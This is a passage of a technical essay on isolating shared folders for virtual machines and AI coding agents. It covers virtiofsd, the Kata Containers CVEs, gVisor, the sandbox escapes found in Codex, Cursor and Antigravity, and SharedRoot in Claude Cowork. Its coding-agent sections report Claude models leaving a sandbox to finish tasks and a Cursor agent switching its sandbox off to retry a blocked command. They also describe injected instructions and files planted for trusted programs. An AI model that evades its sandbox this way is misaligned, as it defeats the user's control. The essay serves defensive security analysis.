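### Why virtual machines that share a folder must trust each other

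According to Hajnoczi's guide, virtiofsd "does not trust inputs from the guest, aside from uid/gid values". If the guest kernel requests a new file owned by UID 1002, virtiofsd creates one. A virtual machine that keeps its whole operating system in a shared folder needs to be able to choose file owners, because system files have several owners. Allowing this does little harm while only one virtual machine uses the folder.

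Suppose Bob's virtual machine also mounts the project folder. Each machine has its own virtiofsd process, but both processes act as root on the same files. If guest code becomes root in Alice's virtual machine, it can read files that only Bob has permission to read and create files that appear to be his. As with AUTH_SYS, the client states its own identity, but virtiofsd checks it even less. An NFS server compares the stated UID with the permission bits and by default squashes root, while virtiofsd leaves the comparison to the guest kernel, which guest root controls.

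Hajnoczi therefore writes that such guests have "a trust relationship". A malicious guest could corrupt the shared data, trick programs in other guests with symbolic links, leave a set-user-ID program for them to run, or fill the disk. He recommends putting the shared folder on its own file system, so a guest cannot use up the host's space, and either closing the parent directory to other users on the host or mounting the folder with options that ignore set-user-ID bits and device files. These measures protect the host and its users, but Bob's virtual machine remains exposed to Alice's.

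### How virtiofsd restricts itself

A bug in virtiofsd could let guest code take over a root process on the host, so virtiofsd restricts its own access when it starts. By default, it enters a private mount namespace in which the shared folder is the root directory. All paths, even absolute ones, are looked up from there, so neither symbolic links nor `..` can lead outside the folder. It also enters its own process and network namespaces, so it can't see the host's other processes and has no network connection.

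A seccomp filter stops the virtiofsd server if it makes a system call that is not on an approved list. The developers compiled the original list by running virtiofsd on several versions of Linux and recording its calls. A library update can therefore stop the server in normal use if the new version makes a call that is not on the list.

The current server is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. According to the documentation for virtiofsd 1.14.0, the server normally keeps eight Linux capabilities and drops the rest. The eight include CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE and CAP_SETUID, because the server has to handle files owned by any user. An intruder who took over the server would need little else to read or change files. The server's restricted view of the file system is therefore the most important defence, since it determines which files an intruder can reach with those capabilities.

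Creating the namespaces for this view requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, so virtiofsd could not start in an ordinary container, according to Red Hat's bug report *virtiofsd sandboxing requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN and does not run in a container*. Roman Mohr commented on the report that his project, KubeVirt, did not need the extra mount namespace because the surrounding container already had one and held only the user's own data. Hajnoczi added a weaker mode for containers, which changes the server's root directory but leaves other mounts in place. A third setting turns the sandbox off, which the documentation advises against.

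Red Hat's *Sandboxed Containers Support for OpenShift* recommends keeping the host's SELinux policy, which limits what each program may access, as additional protection against flaws in virtiofsd. The policy may also block legitimate access to shared host folders until an administrator adjusts it.

### Running the server as Alice

Alice can also run virtiofsd under her own user ID, 1001. The host's kernel then checks each request against her permissions. Root in her virtual machine can't read Bob's private files in the project folder or create files owned by him, because virtiofsd can't either.

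An unprivileged server also can't create files owned by the guest's other user IDs. virtiofsd can translate the IDs to avoid errors. For example, it can store every new file under UID 1001 on the host and show Alice's files under her ID in the guest. It can also map one range of IDs to another, as a user namespace does, or refuse to assign files to IDs in a certain range. If the guest needs files with several owners, Alice can start virtiofsd in a user namespace that includes her subordinate IDs.

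A server that runs as root can also translate IDs, but it keeps CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, which lets it bypass the host kernel's file permission checks. Translating IDs therefore doesn't replace those checks.

virtiofsd can store a guest's extended attributes, which are labels that kernels use for some access rules, under different names on the host. Berrangé (2021), in a change to QEMU's *docs*, warns that a careless choice of names can let any guest user write labels reserved for guest root. Those users could then bypass the guest kernel's access rules.

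virtiofsd still needs the restricted view when it runs as Alice. Her private key is outside the project folder, but her UID, 1001, has permission to read it, so a request that escaped the folder could read the key. Alice can have both protections by running virtiofsd in a user namespace with the project folder as its root directory. The plotting program can then damage only the files in the project folder that Alice could change.

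### Why the server must resolve links safely

Suppose Bob puts a symbolic link in the project folder that points to Alice's key on the host. Normally the link doesn't work in her virtual machine, because the guest kernel reads the link's text and follows it through the guest's own directories, where the key doesn't exist. This protection depends on the guest kernel, so virtiofsd can't assume that every request will stay inside the shared folder.

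The host cannot rely on the guest kernel to check requests, because guest code that becomes root can take over the virtio-fs device and send requests directly, as Kata Containers' *Kata guest escape* (2026) explains. Even an uncompromised guest kernel cannot stop another virtual machine, or a program on the host, from replacing a folder with a link after the kernel checks a name and before the host uses it. The host therefore has to make sure, when it uses a name, that the name does not lead out of the share.

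Changing the server's root directory achieves this but requires either privileges or a user namespace. The openat2 system call requires neither, and it can make the kernel keep a path lookup below a chosen folder. In the mailing-list thread *virtiofsd*, which proposed using openat2, a developer thought it should probably be the default wherever the kernel offers it, but nobody had yet written the patch.

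### CVE-2026-47243: a root server with its sandbox off

Kata Containers normally runs each Kubernetes pod in its own virtual machine. According to its documentation, virtio-fs has been the default way to share files since version 2.0. In May 2026 the project disclosed that one of its configurations had removed virtiofsd's main defences.

The flaw was in the Rust version of Kata's *runtime*, the program that sets up the virtual machines. The runtime started virtiofsd as root, with the sandbox and the seccomp filter off (Bombo (2026), in *CVE-2026-47243*). A root user in the guest could then make virtiofsd create symbolic links in host directories outside the share. In the project's test, this was enough to run code as root on the host.

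Kata had in effect relied on the guest kernel to keep paths inside the shared folder. With the default sandbox, the same absolute path would have led to a place within the share. According to the advisory, the test began with a privileged container only to represent an attacker who had already gained root in the guest, so it does not imply that ordinary containers were safe. A virtual machine is supposed to contain such an attacker, so the flaw removed its main benefit.

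Versions before 3.31.0 were affected when they used the Rust runtime with virtiofsd as a separate process. The advisory confirms the problem with both QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor, two programs that run virtual machines. The Rust runtime has since become more important because Kata 4.0 is built around it, according to Cloud Native Now's *Rust Rewrite Readies Kata Containers for Agent Sandboxing*.

The OSV vulnerability database's entry, *CVE-2026-47243* (2026), rates the vulnerability 9.2 out of 10 (critical), and GitLab's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) rates it 8.7 (high). The scores use different versions of the CVSS scoring system, and both account for the attacker first needing high privileges in the guest.

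Version 3.31.0 fixed the flaw. The public notices link to the code change but don't explain it, so operators who want to confirm the fix should check how the host starts virtiofsd, including its user ID, sandbox mode and seccomp setting.

### CVE-2026-44210: workload settings that chose the shared folder

The same release fixed a flaw that an attacker could exploit without any breakout by guest code. People who create pods can attach named settings to them, called *annotations*. Kata's default configuration accepted an annotation that added arguments to virtiofsd's command line. The runtime checked the annotation's name against a list of permitted names but never checked its value (Kata Containers, 2026).

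The added arguments could replace the shared folder with the host's entire file system. Anyone allowed to create pods could then read or change any file on the host, including password hashes and other pods' data. virtiofsd's restricted view offered no protection, because the arguments could turn it off. Even if it had stayed on, it would have confined virtiofsd only to whatever folder the command line named. The runtime checked which program to start but let the caller choose any arguments, which made it a confused deputy.

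The default was based on the assumption that everyone who could write these settings was trusted to configure the host. Kata's developers had argued about this in 2020, after de Dinechin's *Some kata-runtime annotations can execute arbitrary code* reported that a pod's creator could make the runtime start any program already on the host in place of virtiofsd. Peng Tao wanted annotations off by default, replying that they were meant for service providers, who would check their customers' input. De Dinechin thought ordinary users had good reasons to set some options, such as guest kernel options, and proposed lists of permitted program paths.

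A third developer, David Alan Gilbert, pointed out that these lists did not cover the extra virtiofsd arguments. He noted that the Rust version of virtiofsd let users turn off its sandbox, and said he would not always trust arbitrary arguments to be safe. The 2026 flaw involved the setting he had questioned.

Unchecked annotations remained a problem after version 3.31.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50540* (2026) describes one that let a pod's creator choose which configuration file the runtime loaded from the host. If the creator could also place a file where the host could see it, they could run code as root. Kata fixed this in version 4.0.0.

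CVE-2026-44210 affected the default configuration in versions before 3.31.0, and the project's test used an official copy of version 3.28.0. GCVE (2026) lists severity ratings of 5.8 out of 10 (medium) from GitHub, 9.9 (critical) from the US National Vulnerability Database, and "Important" from Red Hat. GitHub and the US database both rate the attack as easy and the privileges it needs as low, but GitHub used a newer version of CVSS and recorded harm to other systems but none to the vulnerable system itself.

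GitHub's score makes this flaw look much less urgent than CVE-2026-47243, even though exploiting it does not require root in a guest first. That lower priority may be reasonable on a cluster where only administrators create pods, but the critical rating is a better guide where customers can create them. In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a proof of concept for the flaw but no active exploitation.

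The notices do not explain this fix either. Operators who must stay on an older version can remove the annotation from the list of permitted names in the host's configuration.

### gVisor: a separate process for opening files

gVisor, the sandbox whose Sentry process stands in for a kernel, also has to give guest code access to host files. In its original design, the Sentry could not open them itself. It asked the companion process, the Gofer, which looked up the path and handed back an open file. The Sentry could then read and write that file directly. An attacker who took over the Sentry still had to go through the Gofer to open anything else.

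Root inside a virtual machine controls the guest kernel and can send requests directly to virtiofsd. In a gVisor sandbox, root would first have to exploit a bug in the Sentry, which it does not control, before it could send its own requests to the Gofer.

Each file lookup can require an exchange between the Sentry and the Gofer, which slows down programs that open many small files. In 2023 gVisor's developers introduced *directfs*, which they made the default. With directfs, the Gofer gives the Sentry an open reference to the top folder of each mount, and the Sentry does the lookups below it without further requests to the Gofer. A seccomp filter requires the Sentry to open files without following symbolic links. The filter can enforce this because the instruction not to follow links is passed as a number in the system call itself.

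With directfs, an attacker who takes over the Sentry can make more kinds of file request directly to the host's kernel. Directfs makes gVisor faster but removes part of the original separation. The Sentry can still reach only the folders the operator has mounted.

Live sharing also creates extra work for gVisor. If the sandbox is the only user of a folder, the Sentry can cache file information instead of requesting it from the host each time. If Bob edits the same folder from outside, the Sentry must keep checking for changes, or Alice's program may use old data.

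### A private disk instead of a shared folder

A virtual machine can avoid shared folders by keeping its files on a private virtual disk, as Firecracker's guests do. The host then never resolves a path from the guest. If guest code becomes root and claims to be another user, it gains access only to what is on that disk.

The Kata Containers documentation describes block devices as preferable to shared folders for the same reason, but says that avoiding a shared file system between the host and an untrusted container is not always feasible. Lookups can also be faster with block devices because they stay inside the guest.

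Alice loses live sharing. She has to copy the project data onto the disk before the plotting program starts, which takes time and space if there is a lot of it. Bob's later edits don't appear in her virtual machine, and he sees her plots only after she copies them back. Attaching one writable disk to both virtual machines would not help, because an ordinary disk file system is designed for a single kernel to manage, and two kernels writing independently would soon corrupt it.

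If the host mounts the disk to copy the results back, it runs the same risk that led Apptainer to stop mounting users' ext3 images as root. Alice can avoid this risk by having the virtual machine send its results over a restricted network connection, or by reading the disk with an ordinary program that has only her permissions.

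## Coding agents running in the user's own account

A virtual machine gives guest code its own kernel and only the files that someone shares with it. A coding agent on a developer's computer usually starts with much more access. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write programs and run them from the developer's command line or code editor. If Alice starts one in the project folder, the agent and the commands it chooses run as ordinary processes with her user ID, 1001.

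Like the plotting program, the agent can't open Bob's private files but can read whatever Alice can, including her private key, cloud credentials and saved email, unless another rule forbids it. The files it writes also belong to UID 1001, so when other programs decide what to run, they can't tell from a file's owner whether Alice or the agent wrote it.

### Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock

A sandbox adds a second check, which can refuse a request even when the UID passes the first. On macOS, both agents use *Seatbelt*, the built-in sandbox framework. They start each command under a profile, which is a set of rules about files, network connections and system services. The operating system applies these rules to the command and any process it starts.

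On Linux, both use *bubblewrap*, a small program that creates namespaces and gives the command a private set of mounts, where folders can be read-only or missing. A seccomp filter can also block selected system calls. *Landlock*, a Linux feature, lets a process limit which files it and its children can use, without a namespace. In 2025 Codex used Landlock to control files and seccomp to block the network (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). It has since moved to bubblewrap and seccomp, and OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Landlock as a fallback for compatibility.

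The default rules come from Anthropic's current documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Both companies' rules protect some files belonging to Git, the version control program. Claude Code also protects *hooks*, which are commands that a tool runs automatically when certain events occur.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Commands can read | Most files, including credentials | Most files, unless a profile denies it |
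| Commands can change | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders Alice adds | The workspace and temporary folders |
| Network | No domains until Alice or a rule allows them | Off |
| Read-only inside the workspace | Agent and editor settings, shell startup files, Git's hooks and configuration | Git's folder and two folders of agent settings |

With these defaults, a sandboxed plotting program can read Alice's key in either product, but the network rule stops it from sending the key away. Users have a reason to relax that rule. According to course slides from UT Austin, software installations fail in Codex while the network is off. If Alice turns the network on without setting domain rules, Codex's commands can contact any outside server. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the stricter setup that the company's own staff use, in which the sandbox is mandatory and unfamiliar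 domains need approval.

Alice can also forbid reads. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so she has to name hers or block reads outside her working folders. In April 2026, Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned that Codex could read almost anything on a computer regardless of its configuration. OpenAI now documents rules that deny reads of particular paths. The feature is in beta, so Alice should test it on a harmless file before relying on it.

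On native Windows, Codex's strongest mode can run commands under separate user accounts with fewer privileges. This makes the older check on account permissions useful again, because the agent's account doesn't need permission to open Alice's key.

Neither sandbox covers the whole agent. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands but not to the agent's built-in file tools, hooks or connections to outside tools. A sandbox rule that stops a command from reading the key does not stop the file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Codex on macOS instead refuses to run a command when Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy.

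### Approval fatigue

Claude Code could originally read files freely, but it needed Alice to approve each file change, shell command or network request. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that users had approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic attributes this to *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

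The 93 per cent figure doesn't show how many harmful requests users approved. If 93 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 93 per cent of them. Anthropic also found that experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as beginners but interrupted it more often. That could be a reasonable change in how they supervise it, although the company warns that mistakes get harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands.

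In Anthropic's measurements of its own product, Claude Code, the sandbox reduced the number of permission prompts by 84 per cent, because commands inside it can run without asking. This figure measures convenience, and a sandbox with a serious hole could produce the same reduction. Fewer prompts may leave the user with more attention for the remaining ones, but the figure doesn't establish that. It also doesn't describe a fresh installation, where the sandbox is off.

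A better safety argument for the sandbox is that the operating system enforces it whatever command the model chooses. OpenAI's *Sandbox* similarly argues that the user relies on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions. Alice's approval gives little protection when she pastes in an attacker's instructions herself, as an Anthropic employee did in an exercise involving cloud keys.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may offer to run it again outside. The user normally has to agree, but a standing rule that approves the command also approves the unsandboxed retry. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task. The user can turn off unsandboxed retries, but some tools will then stop working.

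Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports similar behaviour in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In a test by the company Forever Security, Cursor's sandbox blocked a command that came from a web page. The agent then switched the sandbox off and retried the command, although nothing on the page had told it to. The result depended on the model and didn't occur every time.

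### Permitted files that trusted programs run later

Suppose Bob's notes contain an instruction meant for Alice's agent, and the agent follows it. The sandbox prevents the agent from writing outside the project folder, so it writes a file inside. Alice's code editor runs outside the sandbox and starts programs named in certain project files. When the editor reads the new file, it starts the program named there with all of Alice's permissions, even though the agent has broken no sandbox rules.

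In 2026, coding agents' sandboxes failed mainly when the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings by the security company Pillar Security, and in almost every case writing such content was all the agent had to do. The findings affected Codex, Cursor, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI and Google's code editor Antigravity.

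| Trusted program | Product | Assumption that failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python extension | Cursor | The Python interpreter in the project was safe to run | Cursor fixed it |
| Git extension | Cursor | Git's settings were always in a folder with the usual name | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 |
| Hook runner | Cursor | The user had written the hook settings in the workspace | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
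| Task runner | Antigravity | The user had written the project's automatic tasks | Google lowered the severity |
| Git | Codex | A command with a harmless name was harmless with any arguments | OpenAI fixed it in 0.95.0 |
| macOS services | Antigravity | The Seatbelt profile listed every dangerous operation | Google lowered the severity |
| Docker's background service | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | A sandbox around the agent also limited what this service did for it | Pillar lists it as fixed, with one advisory |

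OpenAI rated the Codex finding a high-severity bug and paid a reward for it. Google considered both Antigravity findings hard to exploit and had not patched them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

Cursor's flaws involving Git show why it is hard to protect files by name. Tenable's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes an earlier flaw, fixed in version 2.5, that let an agent change Git's settings and hooks. Git then ran the agent's commands outside the sandbox without any action by the user. The flaw Pillar found had the same effect but involved a Git folder with a different name, and Cursor needed another fix.

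Every editor extension can add another kind of file to the list of files to protect. Claude Code now also blocks files that would make the working folder look like a Git repository. Codex follows a pointer to Git's real folder and protects that too, but its default list doesn't include editor settings, so Alice would have to add them herself.

A list of this kind can't cover ordinary source code, because the agent's job is to write it. OpenAI advises users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and shared folders as sensitive, since other tools or people may later run them outside the sandbox. Bob, for example, may run code from the project folder on his own computer, where Alice's sandbox has no effect.

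Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the agent's restrictions where possible and asking the user before the agent changes anything that runs automatically. They also suggest recording whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file, which the shared UID does not show. Pillar sells a product that monitors these handoffs, but the fixes from Cursor and OpenAI suggest the problems were real. Some research sandboxes hold an agent's changes for review, which helps only if the reviewer recognises the dangerous file.

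### Why a container service's control socket gives access to the host

Docker, the container system in Pillar's last finding, has a background service that creates containers. Other programs send it requests through a *control socket*, a connection point that appears as a file. On a standard Linux installation, the service runs as root, so it can start a container that includes any folder on the host and give programs in the container root access to that folder. Anyone who can send requests to the service can therefore read or change almost any file on the host.

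The agent's sandbox doesn't restrict what the Docker service does at the agent's request, because the service is a separate process with its own authority. The service becomes a confused deputy when it uses that authority for the agent. Unlike a careless editor extension, it can also give the agent access beyond Alice's own permissions, including to Bob's private files if they are on the same machine.

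Pillar lists the finding as fixed but cites a single advisory for three products, so users of each one should check its current behaviour. When a user turns on Codex's network proxy, by default it allows no control sockets until the user names one. On Linux, Claude Code blocks them only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter. Anthropic warns that allowing Docker's socket "effectively grants access to the host system".

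Developers who need Docker must weaken the sandbox boundary. Anthropic suggests letting selected Docker commands run outside the sandbox. A narrow exception is safer than a broad one, but these commands run with Alice's full access, and Claude may be able to edit the project file that defines what Docker starts.

### Settings that took effect before consent

Claude Code asks Alice whether she trusts a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project run code before she answered. In the simplest case, Alice downloaded a repository to review a colleague's changes. If the repository included a settings file with a hook, Claude Code read the file during startup and ran the hook before asking her.

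The designers had treated a file on Alice's disk as part of her configuration, although a stranger might have written it. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the agent wait for her consent before reading or running the project's settings. The company now advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

Alice's consent can still have wide effects because, according to Anthropic's documentation, a repository's settings can loosen several parts of the sandbox, for example by listing commands to run outside it. They can't turn off file isolation altogether. If an administrator makes the sandbox compulsory, Claude Code ignores the repository's loosening settings. Alice gets the same protection if she disables retries outside the sandbox when she starts the program, but not if she disables them only in her ordinary user settings.

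### Two path checks in Cursor

Two other flaws in Cursor let the agent write directly outside the workspace. In the first, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026), the sandbox granted write access to each command's working directory, and the agent could choose a directory outside the workspace.

The second flaw involved symbolic links. Before changing a file, Cursor resolved any links in its path to check that the real destination was inside the workspace. If it could not resolve the path, it used the unresolved path and wrote the file without asking. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* explains that a link inside the workspace could therefore lead the agent to write to a file outside it. Cursor should have refused any path it could not resolve.

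Either flaw let an agent replace Cursor's own sandbox helper, so that later commands ran without restrictions. The kernel allowed the change because Alice's UID had permission to make it. If the helper had belonged to root, in a folder that only root could change, the kernel's ordinary file permission check would have protected it even after Cursor's path check failed.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws* reports that the security company Cato Networks notified Cursor in February 2026 and that version 3.0 fixed both flaws on 2 April. The flaws received CVE numbers in June. SecurityWeek gives a severity of 9.8 out of 10. NVD's entry for the link flaw lists 9.3, which GitHub assigned using a newer version of the scoring system.

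Links also made approval prompts misleading. In July, the security company Wiz described *GhostApproval*, a weakness in six coding assistants. Some prompts showed a harmless-looking link in the project when the change would affect a different file. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Claude identified the real target in its reasoning, but Claude Code's prompt did not show it to the user. Windsurf, another AI code editor, changed the file before its accept and reject buttons appeared, so rejecting a change could only undo it. Wiz had no evidence that attackers had used the weakness.

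### Does trusting a folder mean accepting the risk?

Several vendors have rejected such reports, or given them a lower priority, because the attack needs a developer to trust a malicious project. Anthropic rejected the GhostApproval report, saying the user had trusted the folder and approved the change. Google gave a similar reason for lowering the severity of the Antigravity findings. Anthropic and Microsoft also cited the trust prompt when they declined reports from Forever Security about the web browsers built into their coding tools.

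The defence is partly sound. A developer who downloads a project often runs its tests and installation scripts with her full permissions, so a malicious project could steal her key even without an agent. A tool that had to protect her from every program she chose to run would be almost useless for development. A trust prompt can also be a real boundary, as long as nothing from the project runs before she answers it.

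But consent covers only what Alice could consider. The three Claude Code flaws took effect before she could consent to anything, and with GhostApproval she consented to a change that the prompt described incorrectly. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated GhostApproval high or critical and fixed it in their products. Anthropic rejected the report, but Claude Code has also resolved links since version 2.1.173.

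When users trust a folder, they are also judging only what it contains at that moment. Bob can change his notes the next day, and the agent may read web pages or output from outside tools that were never in the folder. Attackers could exploit the two Cursor flaws by getting their text to the agent through a connected tool, without a malicious project. Pillar replied to Google that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk for users of coding agents.

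Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI install plugins. Each let a user pin a plugin to a reviewed version but did not check that it had installed that version, so even a careful developer could end up with code she never approved. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw. As of September, Microsoft had not fixed it, and Google had deprecated Gemini CLI instead, which leaves existing copies exposed.

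Gal Weizman of Forever Security argues that the trust prompt gives users "zero protection", because a coding agent is unusable until they accept it. He offers no measurements, and the claim is too strong, since someone who only wants to look at an unfamiliar project before deciding whether to trust it can refuse. But refusing is not practical for someone who wants the agent to work on the project.

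His team also found that clicking "Trust" on a project can expose files outside its folder. In Codex, Microsoft's editor VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, a page inside a trusted project could read files elsewhere on the disk, including private keys, after the developer clicked a link to it. VS Code and Claude Desktop had a check meant to keep such pages inside the project folder, but it missed background scripts that a page could start. Anthropic declined Forever's report but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October, according to Help Net Security.

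The vendors' defence is therefore reasonable when Alice knowingly runs a project's code with her own permissions, but much weaker when an agent crosses a limit that the product claims to enforce. The sandbox exists because an agent may read hostile text even in a folder its user trusts, so that trust can't excuse the sandbox's failure.

Alice can rely less on these prompts by running the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine, with only the project folder mounted and no credentials inside. Anthropic recommends this for anyone who wants the agent's file tools and hooks behind the same boundary as its shell commands. The agent then can't reach her key, but if she opens the same folder on the host, her editor can still run a file that the agent left there.

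## Claude Cowork: generated code in a virtual machine with connected folders

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs the code Claude writes in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. The user connects the folders she wants Cowork to work on. Cowork appeared in January 2026, according to Notebookcheck. Anthropic chose a virtual machine because a typical Cowork user can't judge whether a shell command is dangerous, so asking her to approve commands would achieve little.

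Suppose Alice runs Cowork on a Mac and connects the project folder that she shares with Bob. Her private key is elsewhere in her home directory. The virtual machine should let Claude's code change the project data but not access the key, even if the code becomes root in the guest.

### The design Anthropic described in May 2026

Cowork's first version ran a virtual machine using the virtualisation software built into macOS or Windows. It mounted the folder Alice had chosen and a folder of Claude's settings, and Anthropic wrote that "nothing else on the host is visible". Credentials stayed in the host's keychain. The guest received only a limited session token, which Anthropic could revoke without affecting Alice's login.

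Cowork offers three modes for a connected folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The last would stop Claude's code from deleting Bob's files, though the code could presumably still overwrite their contents.

Anthropic counted six main isolation mechanisms. Two sit outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent became root. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept minimal because the outer layers "carry the rest". This reasoning is sound, since root can undo most of what a guest kernel enforces, but it means Alice has to rely on the outer two to protect anything from guest root.

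Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, an outside analysis of the March 2026 macOS version, found the same division. Each session ran under its own unprivileged user, and approved folders appeared in that session's directory. The guest's main service, *coworkd*, ran as root with its optional hardening switched off, and the guest had no firewall rules. Pluto concluded that the security boundary was the virtual machine, not anything inside it.

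### Moving the control program to the host

An agent needs a control program, which passes requests to the language model and carries out the actions the model chooses. In Cowork's first version, this program also ran inside the virtual machine, as an ordinary user. Anthropic considered this a security benefit because nothing outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant the agent an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command.

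The drawback was that if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the control program to the host and left code execution in the guest. It also moved the local servers that connect Claude to other software, because they were hard to audit inside the guest, updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some had to communicate with programs on the host anyway.

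Anthropic says the first move had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. The virtual machine does restrict generated code, but the agent also has its own file tools. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, as of June 2026, the control program reads and writes connected folders directly from the host, and permission checks in the application limit it to those folders. The host's kernel would let a program running as Alice open her key, so a mistake in the application's checks could expose the key without an escape from the virtual machine.

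### SharedRoot: a boundary that guest root could remove

On 23 July 2026, Accomplish AI disclosed *SharedRoot*, a way to escape Cowork's virtual machine on macOS. Its researchers connected a folder to a new Cowork session and sent one short message. Lead researcher Oren Yomtov told The Hacker News (*Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM*, 2026) that the agent then read and wrote files across the Mac without a permission prompt. Accomplish estimated that about 500,000 people were running local sessions on macOS. The security company SOCRadar, in *SharedRoot* (2026), found no confirmed cases of attackers using the method.

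According to Yomtov, Cowork gave the guest read-write access to the Mac's entire file system through virtio-fs, but mounted it so that only root in the guest could access it. Claude's code ran as an unprivileged user and could normally access only the connected folders. But the guest kernel contained CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in Linux's network traffic-control code that could make the kernel alter shared file data in memory without first making a private copy. The session's code could use this flaw to become root and open the mount.

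This didn't require the virtualisation software to fail. The host carried out file requests for the folder that Cowork had shared, and that folder was the whole disk. Only a check inside the guest for whether the program was root separated the project folder from Alice's key. Alice needed the virtual machine to contain code even after it became root, but the file boundary held only while the code was not root.

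In the Kata Containers flaw, where virtiofsd ran without its sandbox, Kata had shared a limited folder but failed to keep requests inside it. SharedRoot was different because the share covered the Mac's entire filesystem, so even a server that kept every request inside the share would not have helped Cowork's users. The broad mount also undermined the three folder modes. If Alice had connected a folder as read-only, guest root could still have changed it through the broad mount.

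Cowork's desktop application runs as the logged-in user, so root in the guest gained only Alice's access to the Mac, not root access. If Bob had an account on the same Mac, the permission bits would still have protected his private files.

### Whether the two accounts describe the same version

Anthropic's statement that nothing else was visible refers to Cowork's first version. Accomplish published its findings after Anthropic had begun moving customers to the newer design, and SOCRadar notes that Accomplish's researchers did not say which version they tested. The two accounts probably describe different versions, and neither shows whether the first version already had the broad mount.

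Pluto's analysis offers a little evidence of continuity, because Accomplish recommended a protection for coworkd that Pluto had found switched off in March. But Pluto described the folders visible to a session's user, which would look the same with or without a mount reserved for root.

Anthropic's sentence could also be true in a narrow sense, because Claude ran as an ordinary user and would not have seen a mount visible only to root. But Anthropic also wrote in the same passage that the architecture was designed to make the workspace folder the only thing a compromised Claude could reach until the user added connections to other services. A writable mount of the whole disk defeats that purpose, whichever version introduced it.

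### Why Anthropic closed the report

Anthropic closed Accomplish's report as "informative" and issued no fix in response, according to The Hacker News. The Japanese news site Mynavi News reports in *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026) that Anthropic did not consider SharedRoot a vulnerability in Cowork because it depended on a flaw in Linux and adopting the Linux fix would solve it. SOCRadar's account suggests that Anthropic regarded the researchers' other proposals as defence in depth, meaning extra layers of protection rather than repairs.

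A patched guest kernel stops this particular attack, as Anthropic says. But one of the main reasons to use a virtual machine is that kernels have flaws, and Anthropic's design relied on mechanisms that would keep working even after an attacker gained root in the guest. Yomtov argues that similar flaws regularly appear in the same part of Linux, and that a fix can take some time to reach the copy of Linux that users run. Ubuntu's records support his point about the delay. Two days before the disclosure, Ubuntu still listed several kernel branches as vulnerable or awaiting a fix, and Cowork's guest was running a version of Ubuntu when Pluto examined it.

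SharedRoot has no CVE number of its own, so a company that tracks vulnerabilities by number will find only the Linux flaw. The Linux kernel project scores that flaw 7.8 out of 10, while Ubuntu and Red Hat give it 6.7. These scores cover only the kernel flaw, not the ability of guest root to reach a Mac's whole disk.

News reports disagree about whether Anthropic fixed local mode, sometimes within a single article:

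- The Hacker News refers to users affected before Anthropic "patched" the problem, but also reports that Anthropic issued no fix and that local users remain exposed.
- The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* has the same contradiction, with "addressed" in place of "patched".
- 9to5Mac repeats "patched", and Techzine refers to an update by Anthropic.
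- TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls the problem partially mitigated.

Several of these articles draw on The Hacker News, so they do not independently confirm a patch. The articles are consistent with each other if the "patch" was only a new default that ran Cowork tasks on Anthropic's servers instead of in the local virtual machine. None of them describes a change to the broad mount. Anyone still using local mode should assume that the mount remains unless Anthropic says otherwise.

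The new default may not have been a response to Accomplish. Anthropic's *Release notes* announced remote sessions on 7 July, two weeks before the disclosure, as a way to keep work going after users close their laptops.

### Which changes would have stopped it

SharedRoot needed several conditions at once, so removing any one of them would have broken the chain or reduced the damage. Accomplish proposed most of the changes below, which differ in how well they would protect against the next kernel flaw.

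| Change | Effect on SharedRoot | If another flaw makes the code root |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the guest kernel | Closes this route to root | Alice's whole disk is within reach again |
| Stop ordinary guest users creating user namespaces | Keeps the session's code away from the flawed part of the kernel | The same, unless the new flaw also needs a namespace |
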